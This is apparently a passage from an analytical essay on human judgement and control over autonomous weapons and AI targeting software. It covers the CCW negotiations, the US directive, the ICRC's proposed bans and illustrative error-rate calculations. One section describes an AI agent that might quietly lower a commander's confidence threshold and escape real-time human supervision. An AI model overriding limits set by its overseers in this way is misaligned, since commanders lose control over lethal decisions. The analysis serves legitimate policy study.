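The British group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it is now shorthand for a proposed treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), the ICRC, civil society groups and many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and to require human control over all others. More than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

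The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude approval in name only. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible and accountable only if they have meaningful control. It therefore welcomed draft provisions on guidance, training and interfaces that users can understand. By that standard, an officer who sees only coordinates and a label lacks meaningful control, even though she can stop the strike. In this phrase, "control" also covers much of what a person needs for judgement. The phrase is also vague. Heyns accepted it while allowing commanders to decide in general terms, whereas other supporters want a decision about each target. Two governments can therefore endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets the standard.

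The United States sets its standard in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version keeps the central requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls first on the people who design and buy the weapons. Those who authorise, direct or operate them must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy,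 the Pentagon can change it without the consent of any other government.

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation, which is why the directive uses the word "appropriate". It also distinguished judgement from control, giving the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgement, reflexively pressing a button to approve the strikes it recommends. That example describes the officer with the list fairly well, and better than most definitions of "control" do. But the directive sets no minimum that she could cite if she thought her own judgement played too small a part.

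"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines the United States' term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". How much of each a weapon requires depends on the circumstances. The phrase would be as vague as the others without the list of measures that negotiators attached to it.

| Formula | Who has the duty | What it demands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | States, under a future treaty | Enough control over every autonomous weapon for people to answer for its use, and a ban on weapons without it | None yet |
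| Appropriate levels of human judgment | US officials who design, approve and buy weapons, and the people who use them | A design that leaves room for judgement, and care in use | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | States, mainly through their chains of command | Enough of both for the weapon's use and effects to be lawful, with a list of measures | None, as draft language |

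Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search a road for targets, with no time limit except its fuel. Some supporters of meaningful human control would call the weapon unlawful. Under the US directive, the drone must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator for input. The commander must therefore have definite limits in mind, but the directive does not set a maximum time. The Geneva negotiators tried to be more specific.

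### The December 2025 draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block what every other country accepts. In 2023 they gave a Group of Governmental Experts three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the sessions went on.

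In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), human judgement and control were "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) comply with international law, and with IHL in particular. States "should" secure this through measures that included the following:

- a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
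- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
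- operation within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

The limits on targets, time and area are close to those the ICRC derives from the rules on attacks. The measure on mission parameters protects these limits, because a commander who confines a drone to one road for an hour achieves little if the drone's software can extend that time. The ability to deactivate the drone would have given her some control after launch, but a self-destruct timer also met the requirement, and a timer does not let her call off a particular strike.

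The measures were weaker than the list suggests, because the draft used the word "should". A state that neglected human judgement would have failed to do something it should do, but it would not have broken a prohibition. The draft's prohibitions covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians, all of which IHL already forbids. The draft also repeated the Martens Clause.

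The draft did not settle when a person has to exercise judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had put that question to delegations in 2025. He asked whether compliance with IHL always requires judgement and control when the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise them "in a more indirect manner", before the weapon selects anything. The first answer would require someone to be watching when the drone finds its target, while under the second it may be enough that the commander carefully considered the road, the hours and the target profile that morning.

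### What the final report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The main evidence of how the text changed in the last days before adoption comes from the UN's recordings of the debates, which are not official records and were transcribed by speech-recognition software.

On the morning of 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. The corresponding paragraph in the December draft committed states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. The United Nations' transcript of that day, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should"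 risked weakening obligations that states already have. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not oppose the draft.

Other provisions remained until that draft and were then removed. The version circulated in July required the functioning of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August the ICRC asked states to keep that language, which it saw as a practical application of the ban on indiscriminate weapons. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in this part of the text as agreed terms in IHL, and he added explanations of those terms. Human Rights Watch reported after the session that the final version had nonetheless removed all four ideas, along with the references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons,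 and had narrowed the scope from international law in general to IHL alone.

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records what other delegations found missing. Panama cited the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed the review of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, the technical features of testing, and the practical side of accountability.

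France's list suggests that the rule on mission parameters was dropped late. On the afternoon of 4 September, the Turkish delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. If the rule was dropped, the commander's limits on time and area have lost their clearest protection.

Without the reference to ethical considerations, the text has no place for arguments from dignity and mercy. Under the December draft, a government could have cited "due regard for ethical considerations" as a reason to have someone look at a barefoot man before a drone killed him. IHL does not require that look if he is a lawful target and the weapon has identified him correctly. The loss of predictability and explainability matters for a different reason. IHL still forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited as it requires, but that duty falls on the attacker,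 who often cannot fulfil it unless someone else has built a weapon whose behaviour she can predict. Some of this idea remains in the report, because the chair told the preparatory meeting that its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

He also said that the report includes a requirement for control and human judgement and an explanation of how people exercise them. Italy described them as exercised "directly or indirectly", which appears to answer the question of 2025 in favour of the commander who decides in the morning. The American and Turkish delegates spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgement. Other delegations said "human judgement and control", so it would be unwise to conclude much from the difference.

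### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. Paragraph 25 of the report contains the revised description. The United Nations transcript shows that the chair read his understanding of that description into the record before the group adopted the report. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose and main function don't affect whether it is covered. A drone that can choose its own targets is covered even if its makers intended a pilot to choose them.

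He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation they have identified. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category still falls within the description. The Harpy would therefore be covered, since its operators choose the category "radar" and the munition finds the radar. A missile launched at a tank column that officers have already found would apparently not be covered, even if the missile selects which tank to hit. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction, treating a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

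The distinction depends on how much a person knew about the target beforehand, which is a sensible basis. It is less useful when civilian cars have joined a column by the time the missile arrives.

### One text, several readings

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a legal analysis of the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that also applies to the provisions on judgement and control. A few hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement do not create legal standards beyond existing IHL, and that nobody should read them as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that wherever the text uses "must", each state is bound only by the obligations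 it already has. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Turkey's second point is hard to dispute, since hardly anyone in the talks wanted constant control and the December draft would not have required it. Its first point has larger consequences. If the provisions only restate IHL, their meaning depends on what IHL requires of a person, and states disagree about that. A government that thinks the law regulates only the effects of an attack and one that thinks a human being must make the legal assessment can therefore accept the same paragraph.

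Russia holds that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in IHL terms. Russia calls human control important for ensuring compliance, but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. On that view, no foreign government could call a state's control inadequate so long as its attacks were lawful.

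The United States was more positive about the text and praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances". It wanted more work on how existing IHL rules apply, on when states should review modified weapons, and on voluntary exchanges about national practice. This work would explain existing law without adding new prohibitions. The American position is easier to defend than Russia's, since a state that explains how it applies a rule gives others something to criticise. But it still lets the state that uses the weapon decide what "appropriate" means.

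India also preferred further deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for enough time. China supported developing rules by consensus and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its final week. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties but not enough to open negotiations there, because the CCW decides by consensus.

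### The bans the ICRC wants

The ICRC thinks that restating IHL is insufficient. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. The first would ban developing or using LAWS that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC pointed out that earlier drafts had contained such a restriction, and cited the December measure on "military objects" among others.

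It gave three reasons for the ban on targeting people. First, it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of IHL violations against civilians or against wounded or surrendering fighters. Second, police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals might acquire and modify them. The first reason depends partly on how well the weapons perform, but the other two would still apply if a weapon could recognise surrender perfectly.

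The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. The December draft included a version of this ban, prohibiting LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". That phrase ties the prohibition to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so Turkey and Russia could regard the prohibition as nothing new.

Under the ICRC's scheme, some weapons would be unlawful no matter how much judgement an operator exercised. An autonomous drone that identified its targets by their uniforms would be illegal however carefully the commander chose where and when to use it. The scheme therefore relies less on human oversight than the three formulas do, and more on the people who decide which weapons to build. It would also rule out a future weapon that spared more people than soldiers do, which is Heller's objection to any outright ban. NPR's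 *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) quotes the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds, who says that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

### Two more years

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had also called for negotiations. NPR reported that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

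The delegates reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference president told reporters. He expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

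Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The states did make some progress, because the group's task is for the first time to produce an instrument and not only elements of one. But the consensus rule still applies, and the governments that removed predictability and ethics from the text in September can object to restoring them. No treaty yet explicitly requires human judgement or control over autonomous weapons.

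### Software that only recommends

Whatever the group produces will probably not cover Lavender, because the talks concern weapons that can attack by themselves. Lavender is a decision-support system, which leaves approval to a person, even if that person approves a page of names in a minute. An officer who approves names that quickly may exercise less judgement than a commander who carefully plans a Harpy launch, but of the two systems, only the Harpy falls within the talks.

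A military could exploit the gap by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon, though the chair's reading of paragraph 25 makes that harder. On that reading, capability determines whether a weapon is a LAWS, so a drone that can attack by itself remains one even if its crew normally presses the button. Separate software that sends target nominations to a headquarters cannot attack by itself, so it is not a LAWS. Several of the December provisions would still suit it, including measures against automation bias, understandable interfaces, and training in what the system can and cannot do.

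The General Assembly began a separate process on military AI in December 2024 with Resolution 79/239. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC wrote its 2025 submission on AI for that consultation. In a later resolution, the Assembly scheduled informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026. Neither resolution specifies what a person must know or do before accepting a machine's recommendation.

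The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have gone somewhat further. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* that covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets. They agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. They also agreed that the relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what AI systems produce. The Blueprint, which also applies to decision support, therefore includes the explainability and traceability that the Geneva negotiators cut for weapons.

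The blueprint is not binding, and China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the outcome document, and the United States and China did not. An armed force that follows the blueprint would have to ask whether its officers can explain why the software put a person on a target list. The blueprint does not specify how much of an explanation they need or how long they should have to consider it.

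## How much judgement an AI recommendation leaves to a person

The REAIM blueprint does not specify what an officer should check before she accepts a recommendation. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I partly answers this, because its duty to "do everything feasible to verify" a target makes no exception for targets that software has proposed. A recommendation is therefore one piece of evidence, and the officer has to work out how strong it is and what else she can feasibly find out.

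### What the duty to verify covers

Most legal writing about this duty and AI concerns the operator who approves the target, especially her time, knowledge and biases. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, looks at the whole process and finds several points where a civilian can be targeted by mistake. People decide which class of persons they may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. They choose how to sort individuals into that class and which features to use. The software then sorts them, and an operator confirms or rejects the result. Finally, someone has to locate the person, and a phone that led to him last week may now be with his brother.

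Wolf concludes that the duty applies at every stage where a precaution could lower the risk of attacking civilians, although legal commentaries mostly discuss whether an object qualifies as a military objective. His example is NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO had mistaken for a different building. A careful legal assessment of the intended building would not have protected the people in the embassy. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing took a similar view. It said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly.

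The word "feasible" in Article 57 limits the duty to take precautions, so an army may consider a precaution's military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff, danger to its own troops or missed targets. It cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by saying that restraint was too burdensome. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, but adds that this weighing need not follow the same standard as the proportionality rule.

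A less accurate system therefore calls for more checking. Checking that halves the errors saves many more people if 20 in 100 flagged people are civilians than if one in 100 is. Nobody can say how much checking the law requires until someone has measured how often the system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution to take when software sorts people by such features.

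### What a flag is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% are fighters and lawful targets. An AI system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A human reviewer then removes half of the wrong flags, but also a tenth of the correct ones.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
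| Flagged by the system | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 48% |
| Approved by the reviewer | 8,100 | 4,950 | 13,050 | 62% |

The system classifies almost 99% of the population correctly, yet most of the people it flags are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to one, so the system flags more civilians than fighters even though it flags only 1% of civilians and most fighters. An officer who hears "1% error rate" could easily assume that 99% of the names on her list are fighters. The terminology adds to the confusion, since Wolf himself uses "rate of false positives" both for the share of civilians whom a system flags, here 1%, and for the share of flagged people who are civilians, here 52%, which is the figure the officer needs.

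The flag is still strong evidence. The system is 90 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian, which raises the odds that a given person is a fighter from 1:99 to 90:99. The reviewer's approval adds much less. She approves 90% of the flagged fighters and 50% of the flagged civilians, so her approval is only 1.8 times as likely for a fighter and raises the odds to 162:99. The list of people to attack still includes 4,950 civilians. IHL does not set a percentage for sufficient evidence, and Wolf raises the question without proposing one. But a list on which more than one person in three is a civilian would be hard to defend on any reading of the duty to distinguish.

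How often a flag is correct also depends on whom the army screens. If it runs the same software on 1,000 people seen at front-line positions, half of whom are fighters, the system flags 450 fighters and five civilians, so 99% of its flags are correct. An officer who learned to trust the system at the front would trust it far too much if her headquarters then used it on a whole city, where fighters are a much smaller share of the population.

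At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 18,900 flags takes 105 hours, which a team of 20 could finish in a day. At ten minutes each, it takes 3,150 hours, or almost 20 eight-hour days for the same team. A slower review would presumably catch more errors, but if reviewers still wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct flags, they would have to remove about 96% of the wrong ones for 95% of the approved names to be fighters.

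### Three answers to what the officer must check

The least demanding answer is that the officer checks that the system is working within its tested limits, meaning that the data, the place and the type of target match those in the tests, and then relies on the output. Soldiers treat most equipment this way. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, compares the operator of an AI system to a mortarman, who has to know how to use his weapon but need not understand Newtonian physics, as long as the weapon's developers understood how it worked. One check can cover thousands of recommendations, so it adds little work.

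However, even if the system in the example worked exactly as it did in its tests, 52% of its flags would be wrong. Tested limits also go out of date. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. A system's use can also change. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. Checks on the system therefore have to be repeated, and they show only how reliable its flags are in general, whereas the treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", which suggests attention to the particular person or building.

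A stricter answer is that she must check the evidence for each target. How she does so depends on what the software looked for. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from proxy features that tend to go with them. If the system flags a man because a camera shows him carrying munitions for an armed group, she can look at the picture and see whether he is. If it flags him because he often changes phones and belongs to a certain chat group, he may be a civilian even if the file is accurate. She would have to ask whether there is another explanation, for instance that he repairs phones.

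Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch such mistakes. She can look at some of the data the system used and ask whether the result seems plausible, though he considers it unrealistic for her to reconstruct the whole calculation, given the number of features and the time available. She can also check a feature the system did not use. This second method can be much more powerful if the new evidence is independent. Suppose an observer is ten times as likely to report that someone is a fighter when this is true as when the person is a civilian, and his mistakes are unrelated to the software's. His report would raise the probability that a flagged person is a fighter from 48% to 90%. A second program that used the same phone records would add far less, because it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

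An additional check can also improve the figures without requiring much judgement. Suppose half of the civilians flagged in the example are women, and the armed group has no female fighters. A reviewer who confirmed only that each person was male would remove half of the errors in a few seconds per file. She would know only that each remaining person was male and that the system had flagged him. One disputed press report says Israeli operators using Lavender made only this check.

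The most demanding approach requires the officer to reach her own judgement before she sees the system's output. She cannot then defer to a recommendation, and if she and the system disagree, she has a good reason to look again. But no staff could judge a million people in advance, and if she received only the flagged files, she would already know what the system had concluded. To keep her judgement independent, the army would have to withhold the scores and mix in files of people the system had not flagged. Adding one such file for every flagged one would double the total time for ten-minute reviews to 6,300 hours. For some tasks, judging first is impossible. If software finds a launcher in one of 50,000 satellite images, the officer needs the output to know which image to open.

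Independent judgement is more practical when there are few people to assess. A staff that spends weeks on a few named commanders could have an analyst assess each one without seeing the AI's score. An army could also test a long list by having reviewers assess a sample without seeing the scores. Reviewing 400 flagged files and 400 others would take about 133 hours, at ten minutes each. If the reviewers rejected half of the flagged files, the army would have strong grounds to stop using the list, though the reviewers' own errors would make their estimate of its accuracy less exact.

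Article 57 does not specify which of these answers is right, and an officer may have to combine them. Checking the tested limits takes so little effort that it will almost always be feasible. When software has picked out people by proxy features and has a record like the one in the example, it is hard to see how anyone could verify a target without examining the evidence about that person. Prior independent judgement is a useful extra precaution when there are few targets and plenty of time, but the treaty does not generally require it, and the ICRC's recommendations on decision support do not include it.

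### What a reviewer needs

Checking the evidence for each target requires certain conditions, most obviously time. In 20 seconds an officer can read a name and a score, but she can hardly compare two intelligence reports. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, proposed in 2014 that people must have enough time to deliberate on the nature of a target and the likely incidental harm. But waiting can let a target escape or expose troops to attack, and a fixed minimum would suit few cases. A minute might be ample for a tank in an empty desert, while an hour might be too little for a man in a block of flats. The ICRC instead suggests "tactical patience", in which a force deliberately slows down at certain points in its planning.

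Extra time is of little use to an officer who has nothing to examine. The ICRC wants interfaces to show how the inputs led to the output, how much weight each dataset carried and how current it was, and to let users challenge the result. With that information, the officer in the warehouse example could have seen that her image was two days old. But a score might combine hundreds of weak signals, and the ICRC also warns against giving users more information than they can engage with. A short summary avoids this problem but makes her depend on whoever or whatever wrote it. A reasonable compromise is to show her the few items that mattered most and any evidence against the result, and let her open the originals.

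She also needs to know how often the system is wrong in conditions like hers. An officer who believes that 99% of flags are correct will treat a plausible file as confirmation, whereas one who knows the figure is 48% will look for more evidence. The ICRC recommends that developers record the limits of their testing, including whether they tested the system only in simulation, and share them with users. An error rate does not identify which flags are wrong, and a figure from last spring may not hold after the enemy changes its habits. She can use the figure without knowing how the model works internally, just as a doctor can know how often a test is wrong without knowing its chemistry.

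The reviewer in the example needs real authority to refuse. Assaad and Dorsey write that people must keep the authority to override or question recommendations, particularly when time is short. Formal permission is not enough if her superiors count approvals per hour, because each refusal would lower her score, while she might never hear about the civilians she approved by mistake. Refusals can also be wrong. She releases 900 fighters, some of whom may go on to kill people, so a commander has good reason to examine her refusals. He can do that without punishing honest ones, provided he examines approvals just as closely. The reviews that the ICRC proposes after each operation would help, since they cover how users responded to the system as well as whether its output was reliable.

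The last condition, which follows from the others, is a manageable volume. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each file can check 960 in an eight-hour day. If the system gives them 18,900 at once, the last files will be almost three weeks old when someone opens them. The army then has to add reviewers, reduce the number of flags or accept less checking. Capping the number of flags will keep some fighters off the list, and under Wolf's reading of "feasible" the army may take that military disadvantage into account. But a shortage of time is a weak excuse, because the army sets the pace here too.

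Without these conditions, even a conscientious officer can do little more than hope that the system is right. An officer who has them might still approve whatever the system proposes, and only experiments and experience in war can show how often that happens.

### Thresholds, data and categories

People also make judgements before the system produces any list. One is the choice of threshold, the score at which the software flags someone. In Wolf's example, a profile combines several features, and 99% of the people who match it completely are targets, but only half of all targets match it completely. If the army lowers the threshold to a 90% match, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians. With a given set of features and data, it cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

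In the screening example, suppose a higher threshold means that the system finds 70% of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the civilians. It now flags 7,990 people, of whom 88% are fighters. The list contains 2,000 fewer fighters, but also 8,910 fewer civilians before review begins, whereas the reviewer in the example removed 4,950 civilians. A ten-minute review of each person on the shorter list would take 1,332 hours in total instead of 3,150, and a reviewer with the same success rates would raise the share of fighters to 93%. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore affect more lives than any reviewer does, though the people they work with probably don't call it a targeting decision.

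The choice of training data matters in a similar way. Wolf explains that if most of the fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, the system may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It would then wrongly flag many people as fighters in a town where the civilians belong to the first group. A reviewer who sees one file at a time might never notice the pattern, though the people who assembled the data could have. The ICRC recommends that they use data representative of the place where the system will operate, including how civilians there live and move.

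Defining a category of target requires legal judgement. US forces can designate an armed group as "declared hostile", after which soldiers may attack its members as soon as they have positively identified them, but someone has to decide who counts as a member. If the people who label the training data count the clerks who pay the group's pensions as members, the system will look for people like them. The mistake is then in the definition, so a reviewer who compares each file with that definition will miss it.

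The people who make these early decisions can take weeks, consult lawyers and try out alternatives, and a single correction improves every later recommendation. DiNapoli describes three ways to keep control over an AI system, which are designing and testing it, operating it, and supervising it, and argues that less human involvement in one requires more in another. This works up to a point, since better data and a higher threshold leave fewer errors for the reviewer to find. But nobody at the design stage can know that a particular man left the armed group last month, and even with the higher threshold the system flags 990 civilians.

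It is also uncertain who bears the legal duty. A contractor who labelled photographs two years earlier hardly counts as someone who plans or decides upon an attack. If Wolf is right that the duty covers the choice of features and thresholds, the commander who uses the system must know what those choices were and make sure that someone made them carefully.

### When an AI agent assembles the evidence

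So far, people have chosen the threshold and the data, and the software has applied them. An AI agent can take over some of those choices. The agents discussed here combine a language model with tools and a memory. Given a goal in ordinary language, they plan the steps, carry them out, check the results and try again if they have not reached the goal. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the ethicist Davidovic (2026) describes a commander who says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one. Older software could look only for things people had specified in advance. An agent could search all the available sensor data, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and answer with a probability and the reasons for it.

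Davidovic is concerned with agents that combine intelligence from many sources or help run a battle. They can select which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and when to consult a person. They can break an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, and rearrange those goals when a new radar track appears. In one of her examples, an agent has stored in its memory that tree shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it goes ahead at a lower level of confidence. If an agent treats a fixed confidence threshold as another instruction to interpret, it might in effect lower the threshold without the knowledge of the commander who carefully set it.

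It is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US company Anduril, is built around a language model. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic argues that human judgement over a strike must at least help to explain why that target was hit. If an AI agent has chosen and interpreted the data, most of the explanation lies in what the agent did. She compares the officer who gives final approval to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer has told the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but has left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but to understand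 the mistake we would look at what the police officer left out. Davidovic concludes that when an agent selects the evidence, a final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing".

One reply to Davidovic is that commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to show them, and in her example the prosecutor was misled even though the police officer was human. Davidovic can answer that a person still made the crucial judgement in that case and can be questioned about it. Her argument is persuasive against the idea that final approval is enough by itself, but less so if the officer approving the strike has another source of information. If that officer can open the reports the agent discarded, or send a drone to look at the building, her decision may again explain why the strike did or did not go ahead.

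Davidovic also thinks people could not supervise the agent in real time without another AI system to interpret what it is doing, because it processes too much and makes too many decisions. That is plausible for the thousands of steps behind a picture of the whole battlefield, but checking a single proposed target is a much smaller task. An officer could reasonably ask for the sources behind the proposal, the evidence against it and a list of the thresholds the agent had changed.

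She recommends testing people and agents together, using safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome. For example, a fixed rule could prevent an agent from lowering a confidence threshold without a person's approval. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, but leaves open whether one would be right in principle. She also warns that insisting on human involvement where it has no effect distracts from measures that might work better.

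### Does checking every output defeat the purpose?

Armies buy decision-support software because people cannot read all the data or act on it quickly enough. Some argue that requiring an officer to check every recommendation brings back the delay the software was meant to remove. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) accepts such tools as long as their output informs human judgement and does not replace it. The organisation's 2025 recommendations add that users must cross-check the output against all other reasonably available information. The recommendations would also bar these systems from feeding targets directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

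DiNapoli argues that human control can be real even if a person cannot evaluate everything the machine evaluated, though he does not say that checking is pointless. A conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. Someone who supervises a swarm of drones may be unable to follow each one, but she can correct the swarm when she learns that some of them have acted against her intentions. He compares her to a person making popcorn, who does not control the individual kernels but can stop the microwave if they start to burn.

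As the popcorn comparison shows, that kind of control accepts a few errors, like burnt kernels, but the duty to verify exists to protect each person who might be attacked by mistake. A conductor hears a wrong note at once, but a headquarters may not learn for months, if ever, that it killed a civilian. Supervising the whole system can limit how long a fault continues, but it comes too late for the people already killed. DiNapoli recognises part of this when he says that an operator who works as part of the system must have real understanding and the ability to decide.

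The ICRC does not ask anyone to repeat the machine's work. In the screening example, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000,000 people would take about 167,000 hours, while spending ten minutes on each flagged person takes 3,150 hours. The army therefore keeps 98% of the saving in labour even if it checks every flag. Checking does slow the army down, which is a serious problem when a missile is seconds from a ship, but a smaller one when the target is a man who sleeps at the same address every night.

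The strength of the objection therefore depends on how accurate the system is and how urgent the decision is. In the example, the ten-minute review takes 38 minutes of staff time for each civilian it removes from the list. The army also loses 900 correct flags and some speed, but it would struggle to argue that these burdens outweigh sparing 4,950 civilians. If only one flag in 1,000 were wrong, the same review would take 333 hours for each civilian removed, and it would wrongly remove almost 1,900 fighters from the list to spare nine or ten civilians. An army could then seriously argue that such a thorough check of every flag was not feasible, provided it had measured the error rate in the place where it was using the system.

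## What happens when people review AI recommendations

The screening example used an invented figure for how many of the software's wrong flags the human reviewer removed, which was half. To correct an error, real reviewers have to notice that a recommendation is wrong and then trust their own view over it. Researchers have measured how often people do this in simulated military tasks, and investigators have reconstructed several real cases in which crews or staffs failed to do it.

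### Following bad advice

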